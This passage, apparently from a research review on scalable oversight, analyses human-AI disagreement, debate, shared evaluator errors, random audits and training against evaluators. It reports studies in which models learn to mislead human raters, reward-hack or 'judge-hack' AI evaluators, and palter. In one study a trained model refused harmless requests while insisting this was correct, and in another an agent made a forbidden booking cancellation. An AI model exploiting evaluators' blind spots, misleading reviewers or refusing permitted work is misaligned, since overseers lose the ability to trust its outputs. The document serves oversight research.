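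The benefit here is easier to see partly because the AI's opinion could only add recalls. If reviewers wrongly dismissed it, the woman was no worse off than under routine care, whereas in the London study the AI had replaced a human who might have spotted something. But an extra review adds work, about 6% here, unless the developer also uses the AI to save readings elsewhere.

GEMINI does not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed women had cancer. At the rate found among the recalls that the London arbitrators overruled, about 40 of them would have had a cancer that routine screening missed. This is a rough guess, because GEMINI used a different AI system with its own threshold.

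### Hiding the source without hiding the evidence

The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study could tell which opinion came from the AI, because the AI's marks were on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper. It is therefore unclear whether they rejected the AI's evidence or just distrusted the AI.

An adjudicator who knows which judgment came from the AI can settle a dispute by reputation, siding with the AI if they trust it and with the human if they don't, whatever the item contains. The developer then pays for a verdict that a default rule would have given for free. Counting how often each side wins also becomes misleading, because the count partly measures what adjudicators already believed.

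But knowing the source can also be useful. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomisation. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women as second readers, with a first reader's marks already on the images. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist, and the second readers were told which in only half of the cases. All marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source.

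Second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they did not. They had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical failures beforehand, so when they knew the source, they probably knew which mistakes to look for. The AI in this study also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, so second readers had good reason to check its marks more carefully.

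Hiding the source did not prevent wrongful dismissals either. First readers correctly marked a cancer 316 times, and second readers dismissed 13 of these marks. All 13 came from the AI, seven when the second reader knew the source and six when they did not. The AI's marks may have been less convincing even when their source was hidden, perhaps because the tumours were subtle or because there were false alarms around them.

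The source of a judgment is hardest to hide when the evidence is text, because an AI judge usually gives fluent reasons, while a paid rater may give only a label. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the two adjudicators saw the original human label and both AI models' reasons, so they had arguments only for the models' side. Both adjudicators had also co-written the paper. If they could not agree, the researchers took a majority vote of the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When both models opposed the original label, one adjudicator's support was enough for them to win.

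Removing the AI's reasons would make the contest fairer, but the adjudicator might then miss a source that only the AI had found. A reasonable compromise is to collect the verdict in two stages. The adjudicator first judges the item alone, then sees the evidence from both sides in the same format and in random order, and can revise the verdict. Cecil and Freedman used a similar sequence, in which medical experts judged each section before reading the comments about possible errors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a related arrangement in which radiologists did their own reading without the AI's results but could see them at the meeting that settled the case. If the developer keeps both verdicts, it can check whether the evidence improved the decisions. It could also add a third stage that reveals which side supplied which evidence, to test whether knowing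 this helps as it did for the second readers.

### Debate and disagreement resolution

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still recognise the better argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a method based on human mediation. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models disagreed and exactly one was right.

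Their method, Disagreement Resolution, has four steps.

1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the "crux", meaning the premise or step of reasoning on which they differ.
2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is to be correct.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's, and explains why.
4. The models repeat this for up to five turns or until they agree. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

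In the debates, the models had to defend their original answers throughout. The researchers also tested independent advice, in which the judge read separate arguments from both models. The table gives the judge's average accuracy for two pairs of models.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
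| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's answer, every time | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution clearly beat debate on average, but debate was a weak baseline. A coin flip between the two models' answers would be right 50% of the time. Always taking the better model's answer did slightly better on average than Disagreement Resolution, without any discussion. This default requires the developer to know which model is better, but a small set of questions with known answers would usually show this. Disagreement Resolution beat the default for only one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, by 2.7 points.

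The judge also had very little to do. If it always accepts an agreed answer, and otherwise picks the right side with probability $q$, its accuracy is approximately

$$P(\text{both models end up right}) + q \cdot P(\text{they still disagree}).$$

The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the second term was very small. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy figures therefore imply that both models settled on the wrong answer in roughly a third or more of the disputes, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Such an item would leave the disagreement subset with a wrong label and no sign of doubt. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth.

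Whether debate helps people matters more for oversight. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% for people who instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer.

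The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, and the debate group started below chance, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. The final difference of about 9 points could also be due to chance, because the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, judging from the percentages. But accuracy also rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in another group that read debates before discussing them, which makes a real benefit more likely.

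AI judges did not benefit reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants an AI to settle disputes by reading a debate should first test that model on items with known answers, since debate may make its judgments worse.

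Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. People were most accurate, at 65.3%, when they voted after the debate and each vote was weighted by the person's confidence. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. When these panels could discuss without having to agree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

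These results support collecting separate verdicts from several adjudicators and counting them. The breast-screening arbitrators instead discussed each case in pairs until they agreed. Nobody has tested whether separate votes would have caught more of the 93 cancers, but recalling a woman whenever either arbitrator wanted to would at least have prevented one from talking the other out of a correct recall.

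## Errors on which the human and the AI agree

Premise 4 is that developers can bound the number of shared errors, which never reach an adjudicator because the human rater and the AI judge agree on the wrong label.

### The worked example with shared errors

In the worked example, the human is 80% accurate and the AI is 88% accurate, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.4% of items. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 8% of items, with the same accuracies.

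| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70.4% | 76% |
| Only the AI right | 17.6% | 12% |
| Only the human right | 9.6% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 2.4% | 8% |
| Disputed items | 27.2% | 16% |
| AI's error rate on disputed items | 35% | 25% |
| AI's error rate on agreed items | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy after perfect adjudication | 97.6% | 92% |

When the human and the AI make more of the same errors, their agreement rises from 72.8% to 84%, although neither has become more accurate. The AI still gets 120 of every 1,000 items wrong. If its errors were independent of the human's, 96 of them would be among the disputed items, but with this much overlap only 40 are. Perfect adjudication of the disputes therefore raises the AI's accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 9.6.

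The case for sending disputed items to experts first also gets weaker. A hundred expert labels would correct 25 of the AI's mistakes on disputed items, compared with 9 or 10 on agreed items. With independent errors, the figures were 35 and 3.

A developer who sees disputes fall from 27.2% to 16% between two versions of a judge therefore can't tell why from those figures alone. If the human and the AI had both improved to about 91% accuracy and still made independent errors, disputes would also fall to 16%, and both would be wrong on about 8 items in 1,000, compared with 80 in 1,000 in the table's second column. A new judge trained on the raters' labels, for example, might agree with them more because it had learned their mistakes.

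### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by writing a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then correlating the two lists. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. It is about 0.43 in the table's second column.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI judges (five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts). The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.206. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

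$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which for these ten is about 3.5. If further judges had the same correlation, no number of them would be worth more than $1/0.206$, or about 4.9. The formula is about the precision of an average and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Larger panels can do even worse. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes on language-inference tasks. The panel's spread of answers matched the spread among many human labellers about as closely as two to four human labels per item would.

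More accurate judges share a larger fraction of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The accuracies and correlations imply that two of these judges are wrong together on about 5% of pairs, which is 60% of each one's errors. Two of the small judges are wrong together on about 16% of pairs, or 47% of each one's errors. The stronger judges therefore share fewer errors in total, but comparing them with each other exposes a smaller fraction of their errors.

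Some of that 0.56 may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, two judges that were really 96% accurate, with independent errors, would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.46, because both would be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation for their ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test is weak evidence about judges that are wrong on only 8%.

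*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models and 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more than 33% of the time. The overlap still affects evaluation, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. The judges in this study consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

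### Judges of different designs

AI judges built in different ways can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev and Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. From each of seven datasets with graded scales, they took the 12 items on which Jev was most confidently wrong and compared its verdicts with those of three ordinary AI judges. Of the ordinary judges' 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong verdict, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

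Many of these "errors" may be differences of opinion. Several people had rated 72 of the items on which Jev was confidently wrong, and they disagreed with each other on 62. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew. For essays by learners of English, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the three ordinary judges. A developer who compared these judges only with each other would have found broad agreement, but comparing them with the human raters would have immediately shown that they marked harshly.

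Leniency that AI judges share is just as hard to detect. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. These were two of the strongest models in the test, so the judges' shared leniency inflated the leading scores.

### Wrong labels that agreement would have confirmed

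In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that detect invented references in academic papers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) had three AI models label 132 references as real or invented. The majority vote was right on 97.5% of the 80 invented references, but on only 32.7% of the 52 real ones. These 52 were far from typical, because the researchers had originally labelled them as invented and corrected the labels after an audit. The researchers also counted a model's "uncertain" as "invented".

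All 52 references had once carried the same wrong label, so they can be used to test whether an agreement check would have caught it. The majority vote of the three models repeated the wrong label on 35 of them, so a developer who compared the old labels with the vote would have found only the other 17 in dispute. Voting also hid useful information, since DeepSeek-V3.2 alone was right on 87.1% of the 132 references, while the majority was right on 72.0%. The three models often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.24, so requiring a unanimous verdict would have left more references open for review.

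Running the same judge again is an even weaker check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied customer-service agents that can change an airline's or a shop's records. In one conversation, the agent politely cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations and found 11 with such a forbidden change. The AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. Across 2,160 conversations, it gave the same verdict on a second run 98.2% of the time, so rerunning it would rarely have revealed a problem. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also compared two small judges and found that the more consistent one followed human ratings less closely.

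A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A simple rule, which failed any conversation where the records changed when they shouldn't have or didn't change when they should have, caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. However, someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the rule can't detect when an expected change has the wrong content.

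The two people had independently objected to 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. Comparing human and AI labels would therefore have put nearly all of them in the disagreement subset.

### Errors that people share with AI

Most of this evidence compares AI judges with one another, and people could still catch the errors that those judges share. To measure how much human and AI errors overlap, a study needs a human label, an AI label and a reference label for the same items. Three studies from earlier sections allow at least a rough calculation of this overlap.

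| | Human wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, measured | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 37.5% | 34.7% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 0.39 |
| Xu and colleagues | 50.1% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 0.28 |
| Jain and colleagues, 280 sentences | 32.7% | 39.5% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 0.10 |

With these correlations, the human and the AI in the worked example would both be wrong on 3.7% to 7.5% of items, so the 8% in the second column is slightly too high.

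None of the three figures is a clean estimate for an ordinary batch. Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used some tasks with more than two answers, so some of their "both wrong" items would still have been in dispute because the human and the AI gave different wrong answers. Xu and colleagues also combined very different datasets. If one dataset is hard for everybody, the pooled errors are correlated even if errors within each dataset are independent. The 280 fact-checking sentences have only two possible labels, but selecting them by low AI confidence left out most of the easy ones that the human and the AI would both get right, which probably lowers the correlation.

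In the breast screening study by Warren and colleagues, both human readers initially chose not to recall 44% of the 723 women with cancer. When the AI was the second reader, it and the first reader both missed 35%, or about 250 women. The AI seems to have shared fewer misses with the first reader than the second human did, although some of the difference is because the AI also recalled more healthy women. An arbitrator who reviewed only disputed cases would have missed all of these cancers, some of which were probably not yet visible.

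### What disagreement can prove without reference labels

Disputes can prove that a rater or a judge is not accurate enough, even if nobody knows the right answers. On a yes/no task, one party is wrong in every dispute, so their two error rates must add up to at least the share of disputed items. If each has to be right at least 90% of the time, their error rates can't add up to more than 20%. A batch with 27.2% disputed items therefore proves that at least one of them falls short. In general, for a required accuracy $r$ and a disputed share $d$, at least one must fall short whenever

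$$d > 2(1-r).$$

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this reasoning to tasks with several labels and a required accuracy on each.

1. Assume that the batch truly contains a certain number of items with each label, such as 30 harmful and 70 harmless.
2. Work out how many right answers each judge could have given, considering how often it used each label.
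3. Check whether any of these possibilities would let every judge meet the required accuracy.
4. Repeat this for every possible mix of true labels. If no mix works, at least one judge falls short.

The totals alone can show that the rater or the judge is making errors. If the rater flags 5 of 100 replies as harmful and the judge flags 40, they must disagree on at least 35, so they can't both be 90% accurate. Comparing individual replies can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the totals. If two judges each flag 50 of the 100 replies but never the same one, their totals match even though they disagree on every reply.

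When the human and the AI disagree on an item that has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the item has no single right answer, the disagreement may reflect a vague policy rather than a bad judge.

The alarm can easily fail to go off, though. In the second column of the worked example, the human and the AI are both less than 90% accurate, but only 16% of items are disputed, which is below the 20% limit. Fewer items are disputed because the human and the AI make some of the same errors. The alarm would go off only if the developer required more than 92% accuracy.

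Full agreement between a human rater and an AI judge doesn't show how accurate their labels are. Suppose they give the same labels to 1,000 items. Those labels could all be right or all be wrong, and the two would agree fully in either case. Adding a third judge that also agrees doesn't rule out the possibility that every label is wrong. Measuring accuracy requires some outside information about the right answers.

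### Auditing agreed items

A developer can get that information by having experts check a random sample of the agreed items. If a share $p$ of these items is wrong, the probability that $n$ random checks find no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of $n$ agreed items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 checks, the limit is 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. A batch of 100,000 agreed items could therefore still contain up to about 1,000 shared errors after 300 checks found none. Lowering that limit to 100 errors would take 3,000 checks without an error. The limit depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the batch, so larger batches need a smaller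 share of their items checked. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* checked 100 undisputed cases, which could at best have shown that fewer than 3% were wrong.

An audit that finds errors also gives an upper limit on the error rate among agreed items, about 1.6% for one error in 300 checks and about 2.6% for three. The developer can then combine the audit results with those from the disputed items in a weighted estimate for the whole batch.

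Even a small audit can help explain a rise in agreement. If disputes have fallen to 16% because the human and the AI are each about 91% accurate, an audit of 100 agreed items should find about one error. If disputes have fallen because of shared errors, as in the worked example, the audit should find nine or ten. The developer should repeat the audit for each new model or judge, because a model may learn to produce errors that both the rater and the judge miss.

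Random audits are much less useful for rare, serious mistakes. If the rater and the judge both miss a harmful reply in one of every 10,000 items they agree on, checking 300 of those items has only a 3% chance of finding one. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks that find no missed harmful replies.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If expert auditors overlook half of the shared errors, up to 2% of the agreed labels could still be wrong after 300 clean checks, not 1%. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the earlier labels, and preferably look for evidence themselves instead of reading what the rater and the judge read.

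Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, explain why adding reviewers with the same bias doesn't help. If a system starts with even odds and gets three matching verdicts from judges that are each right 88% of the time, treating the verdicts as independent will make it 99.7% confident in the label. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, its confidence should be only 88%. Yang and colleagues prove that a system that ignores a lasting shared bias can become arbitrarily close to certain of a wrong label.

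They also tested this with AI reviewers that saw the same background notes, some of them misleading. One note dated the publication of *The Hobbit* a day late, and two models accepted the wrong date. A third model, which had not seen the note and searched for its own evidence, corrected the label. The test is mainly an illustration, because it covered only 40 claims. The method that ignored shared bias got one wrong, and the method that allowed for it got none wrong.

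Adding a very different AI judge can turn some shared errors into disputes, but it also creates many disputes over items the first judge got right. In the RewardBench data, the errors of the strongest models and those of the small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. By a rough calculation, a small judge would disagree with a strong one on about 35% of pairs and expose 55% of the strong judge's errors, but the strong judge would be wrong in only about one in eight of those disputes. A second strong judge would disagree with the first on about 6% of pairs and expose 40% of its errors, and the first judge would be wrong in half of those disputes. The small judge is more useful for deciding which agreed items to audit more heavily than for producing disputes to settle. Every agreed item still needs some chance of being audited, because the small judge would also get the other 45%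 of the strong judge's errors wrong.

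## What happens when a model is optimised against the subset

Premise 5 is that disputes still point to likely errors after a developer has used them in best-of-n selection or in a training reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes choosing an output that several evaluators consistently support over one that a single evaluator rates exceptionally highly. It warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose blind spots its members share.

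Optimising a model against the disputed items can move errors into outputs that both the human rater and the AI judge approve. It can also produce more disputes than reviewers can settle. If the rule for settling disputes is predictable, optimisation can favour outputs that benefit from it.

### Errors that both the rater and the judge approve

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right. The rater and the judge both approve 90% of these right answers and disagree about the other 10%. Another 27% of the model's answers contain mistakes that exactly one of them catches, so these are disputed too. The remaining 3% contain convincing mistakes that neither ever catches. The developer keeps only the answers that both approve, trains the model until its new answers have the same mix as those it kept, and repeats the process.

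| Rounds of training | Wrong answers | Disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 26% | 7.4% |
| 30 | 50% | 5.0% |

The first round removes every mistake that either evaluator catches. After that, convincing mistakes make up a growing share of the batch because both evaluators always approve them, while a tenth of the right answers drop out each round. From the first round on, every disputed answer is right. After round 30, half of the batch is wrong, but experts who checked only the disputes would find no wrong answers.

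Settling disputes would still help. If experts correctly settled every dispute before the developer decided what to keep, right answers would no longer drop out and convincing mistakes would stay at about 4%. If experts could settle only a random third and the developer discarded the other two thirds, about 25% of answers would be wrong after 30 rounds.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking, in which a model scores higher without doing the task better, happens when training increases the bias term. If both the rater and the judge must approve an output, training can still exploit any bias they share.

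### More disputes than reviewers can settle

If 600 disputes arrive each day and reviewers can settle only 200, each dispute has a one-in-three chance of review when reviewers choose at random. If they instead review disputes in the order they arrive, the backlog grows by 400 a day, and a dispute that arrives at the end of the tenth day will wait 20 days.

The extra disputes can do harm even if the AI judge is right about all of them. Suppose reviewers have time to check 200 disputes, and the 200 they receive include 70 mistakes by the judge. They find all 70. If 400 more disputes arrive that contain no mistakes by the judge, reviewers who choose 200 at random will find only about 23 of the 70. They could check all 600 by spending a third as long on each, but their verdicts would probably become less accurate.

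Training can make disputes more common if the developer scores a disputed output higher than one that both the human rater and the AI judge reject. For example, an output might score 1 if both approve it, 0 if they disagree and −1 if both reject it. Training then favours faulty outputs that one of them approves over faulty outputs that both reject.

### Predictable ways of settling disputes

If a developer always sides with the AI judge, the model is in practice trained against that judge alone, because the rater's objections have no effect. Sending people only the outputs the judge is unsure about creates a similar weakness. No person sees the outputs on which the judge is confidently wrong, so training can make them more common without anyone noticing.

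Research on "learning to defer" studies systems that decide whether to handle a case themselves or pass it to another decision-maker. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who manipulates the inputs can misdirect cases or overwhelm the decision-makers. It proposes a method, SARD, that guarantees optimal allocation under such manipulation. It isn't clear whether the guarantee would hold for a language model that has adapted to the routing rule during training.

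A company can also release a model despite disagreement about whether it should. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward. Users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, then withdrew the update within days and called its decision to release it "the wrong call".

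This dispute was between users and experts, not between a human and an AI. But the users' approval was close to what training had rewarded, so it was weak evidence against the experts' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when other measures look good.

### Evidence from training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make errors harder for people to detect. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

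Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, human approval of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, approval rose by 18.3 points.

The people who judged the outputs had not supplied the training rewards. For the questions, the rewards came from AI models trained on other people's judgements, so optimising against an AI evaluator produced errors that also misled human evaluators. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The overlap between the errors missed by the reward and those missed by people was therefore partly by design. More time or harder tests might have exposed many of these errors.

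*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on human feedback increased both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, over 80% of answers received the top rating, but in a shopping task the model made more unverified claims and did more "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

Later studies mostly used AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason and was right on 76–88% of problems, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points.

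Zhou also had the answers assessed by judges that played no part in the training. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1-8B rejected 52% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones before the training, and 43% and 35% afterwards. It had been about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but was now only 1.2 times as likely. Llama still disagreed with the training judge on many answers, but its rejections were much less useful for finding errors.

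In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary reinforcement learning in 12 combinations of small models and judges. The judge accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge may not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve.

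Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The strongest ended up accepting about half, compared with 76–99% for the others. In one answer it accepted, every step was correct except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

People can sometimes see a problem that several AI judges miss. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasoned before scoring. A stronger judge also rated the model's outputs highly, and on a separate creative-writing benchmark GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. But when the researchers read 100 outputs, they found that the model consistently refused harmless requests and insisted that this was correct. A human rater would probably have disputed the judges' high ratings of nearly every output.

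Training can also improve a model before making it worse, as in the worked example. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model for convincing an evaluator that its answers were correct. The model's accuracy on school maths rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators did not prevent the collapse. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models share some errors.

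These studies suggest that the effect of optimising a model against the disputed items depends on which errors the human and the AI share. They provide evidence about only parts of this kind of oversight, because none of them trained a model on human-AI disagreement or measured how many disputes reviewers would have had to settle.

Developers can also overfit the judge to a small set of human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions researchers tuned until it matched human labels on 12 of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched on 28. If the 54 included the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A developer who tunes a judge on settled disputes should therefore test it on new items before concluding that disputes have become rarer.

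### Training pressure and deliberate exploitation

In the worked example, convincing mistakes become more common because reviewers approve them, whether or not the model has any information about the rater or the judge. The model doesn't need to exploit the review process deliberately, by representing how reviewers work and choosing its outputs accordingly.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests this explanation by examining whether training exploits the flaws that a model's outputs already trigger. To check the method, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer in a certain wrong format. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model not seeded with this behaviour produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the flaw. A mistake may therefore need to occur fairly often by chance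 before training can reinforce it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as a possible result of training, without inferring an intention to deceive. An answer with invented references can earn as much reward as one with real ones until someone checks.

Developers can't assume that a detector for deliberate deception will also find the misleading outputs that ordinary training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but no better than chance at detecting misleading outputs that came from ordinary training.

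To look for deliberate exploitation, researchers can tell the model about a change in the review rule without training it further. If its errors immediately shift to outputs that reviewers no longer check, the model is responding to information about the rule. If they shift only after more training, ordinary training pressure is a more likely explanation.

### Whether a human-AI pair is harder to exploit

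Jain and colleagues argue that a human and an AI together may resist reward hacking better than either alone, because an output that exploits a weakness of one may not fool the other. They also suggest that people may be harder to exploit in general. They did not test either claim by training a model. The harmless requests refused in the study by Liu and colleagues are a good example of what they mean.

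The argument holds only if the human and the AI make different errors on the outputs that training produces, which is a stricter condition than making different errors on an ordinary batch. In the worked example, only one wrong answer in ten fools both evaluators at the start, but every wrong answer fools both after the first round of training.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a second evaluator can help when a developer selects the highest-scoring of $K$ outputs. Suppose each evaluator's score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors follow roughly a bell curve and have no constant bias, the chosen output's average score will exceed its true quality by at most

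$$\sqrt{\sigma^2(1+\rho)\ln K}$$

on average. With independent errors, this limit is 29% lower than with one evaluator. With correlations of 0.10 to 0.39, as in the earlier estimates for humans and AI, it is 26% to 17% lower. But going from 4 candidates to 1,000 more than doubles the limit, so a large search can easily outweigh the benefit of a second evaluator. The calculation also assumes that the errors keep the same general pattern, which may not hold when training adapts a model to its evaluators.

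Both evaluators also have to assess each output. In the DeepMind study's routing system, the AI alone labelled about 85% of the sentences. A model trained against that system would only have to fool the AI on those sentences, no matter how much the human's errors differed from the AI's.

### Random audits and penalties

A developer can audit a random 2% of all outputs, including those that both evaluators approve. If a fault occurs in 50 outputs, the chance of selecting at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. For a fault that occurs only once, the chance is 2%.

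Random audits therefore suit faults that training has made common. But correcting only the audited outputs isn't enough. If the developer in the worked example audited 2% of the approved answers and discarded the mistakes it found, over a third of answers would still be wrong after 30 rounds. The developer has to look for similar outputs or penalise the fault in training.

The theory of audit games studies how to choose audit rates when the party being audited responds to them. In the model used by Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, a false report is worth its payoff minus the audit probability times the penalty. Applied to training, a convincing mistake loses its advantage over a right answer when the audit probability $p$ satisfies

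$$p > \frac{g}{F},$$

where $g$ is the extra reward the mistake earns on average and $F$ is the penalty if an audit catches it.

In the worked example, convincing mistakes always earn approval and right answers earn it 90% of the time. If approval is worth 1 point, $g$ is 0.1. An audit that only takes the point away would have to cover more than 10% of approved answers. With a penalty of 5 points, it would have to cover more than 2%. But if auditors sometimes penalise right answers, large penalties could make a model evasive.

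This may help explain why, in the study by Rentschler and Roberts, showing the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of training questions largely prevented the collapse in accuracy. They suggest that the true answers anchored the evaluator's standard of correctness. The penalty for a wrong answer was probably also large, because the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that an answer was correct. If seeing the true answer lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.0001, the model loses 9.2 points. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gains it less than 0.1, so a 1% risk of the loss roughly cancels the gain.

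### Protecting review time and varying the rules

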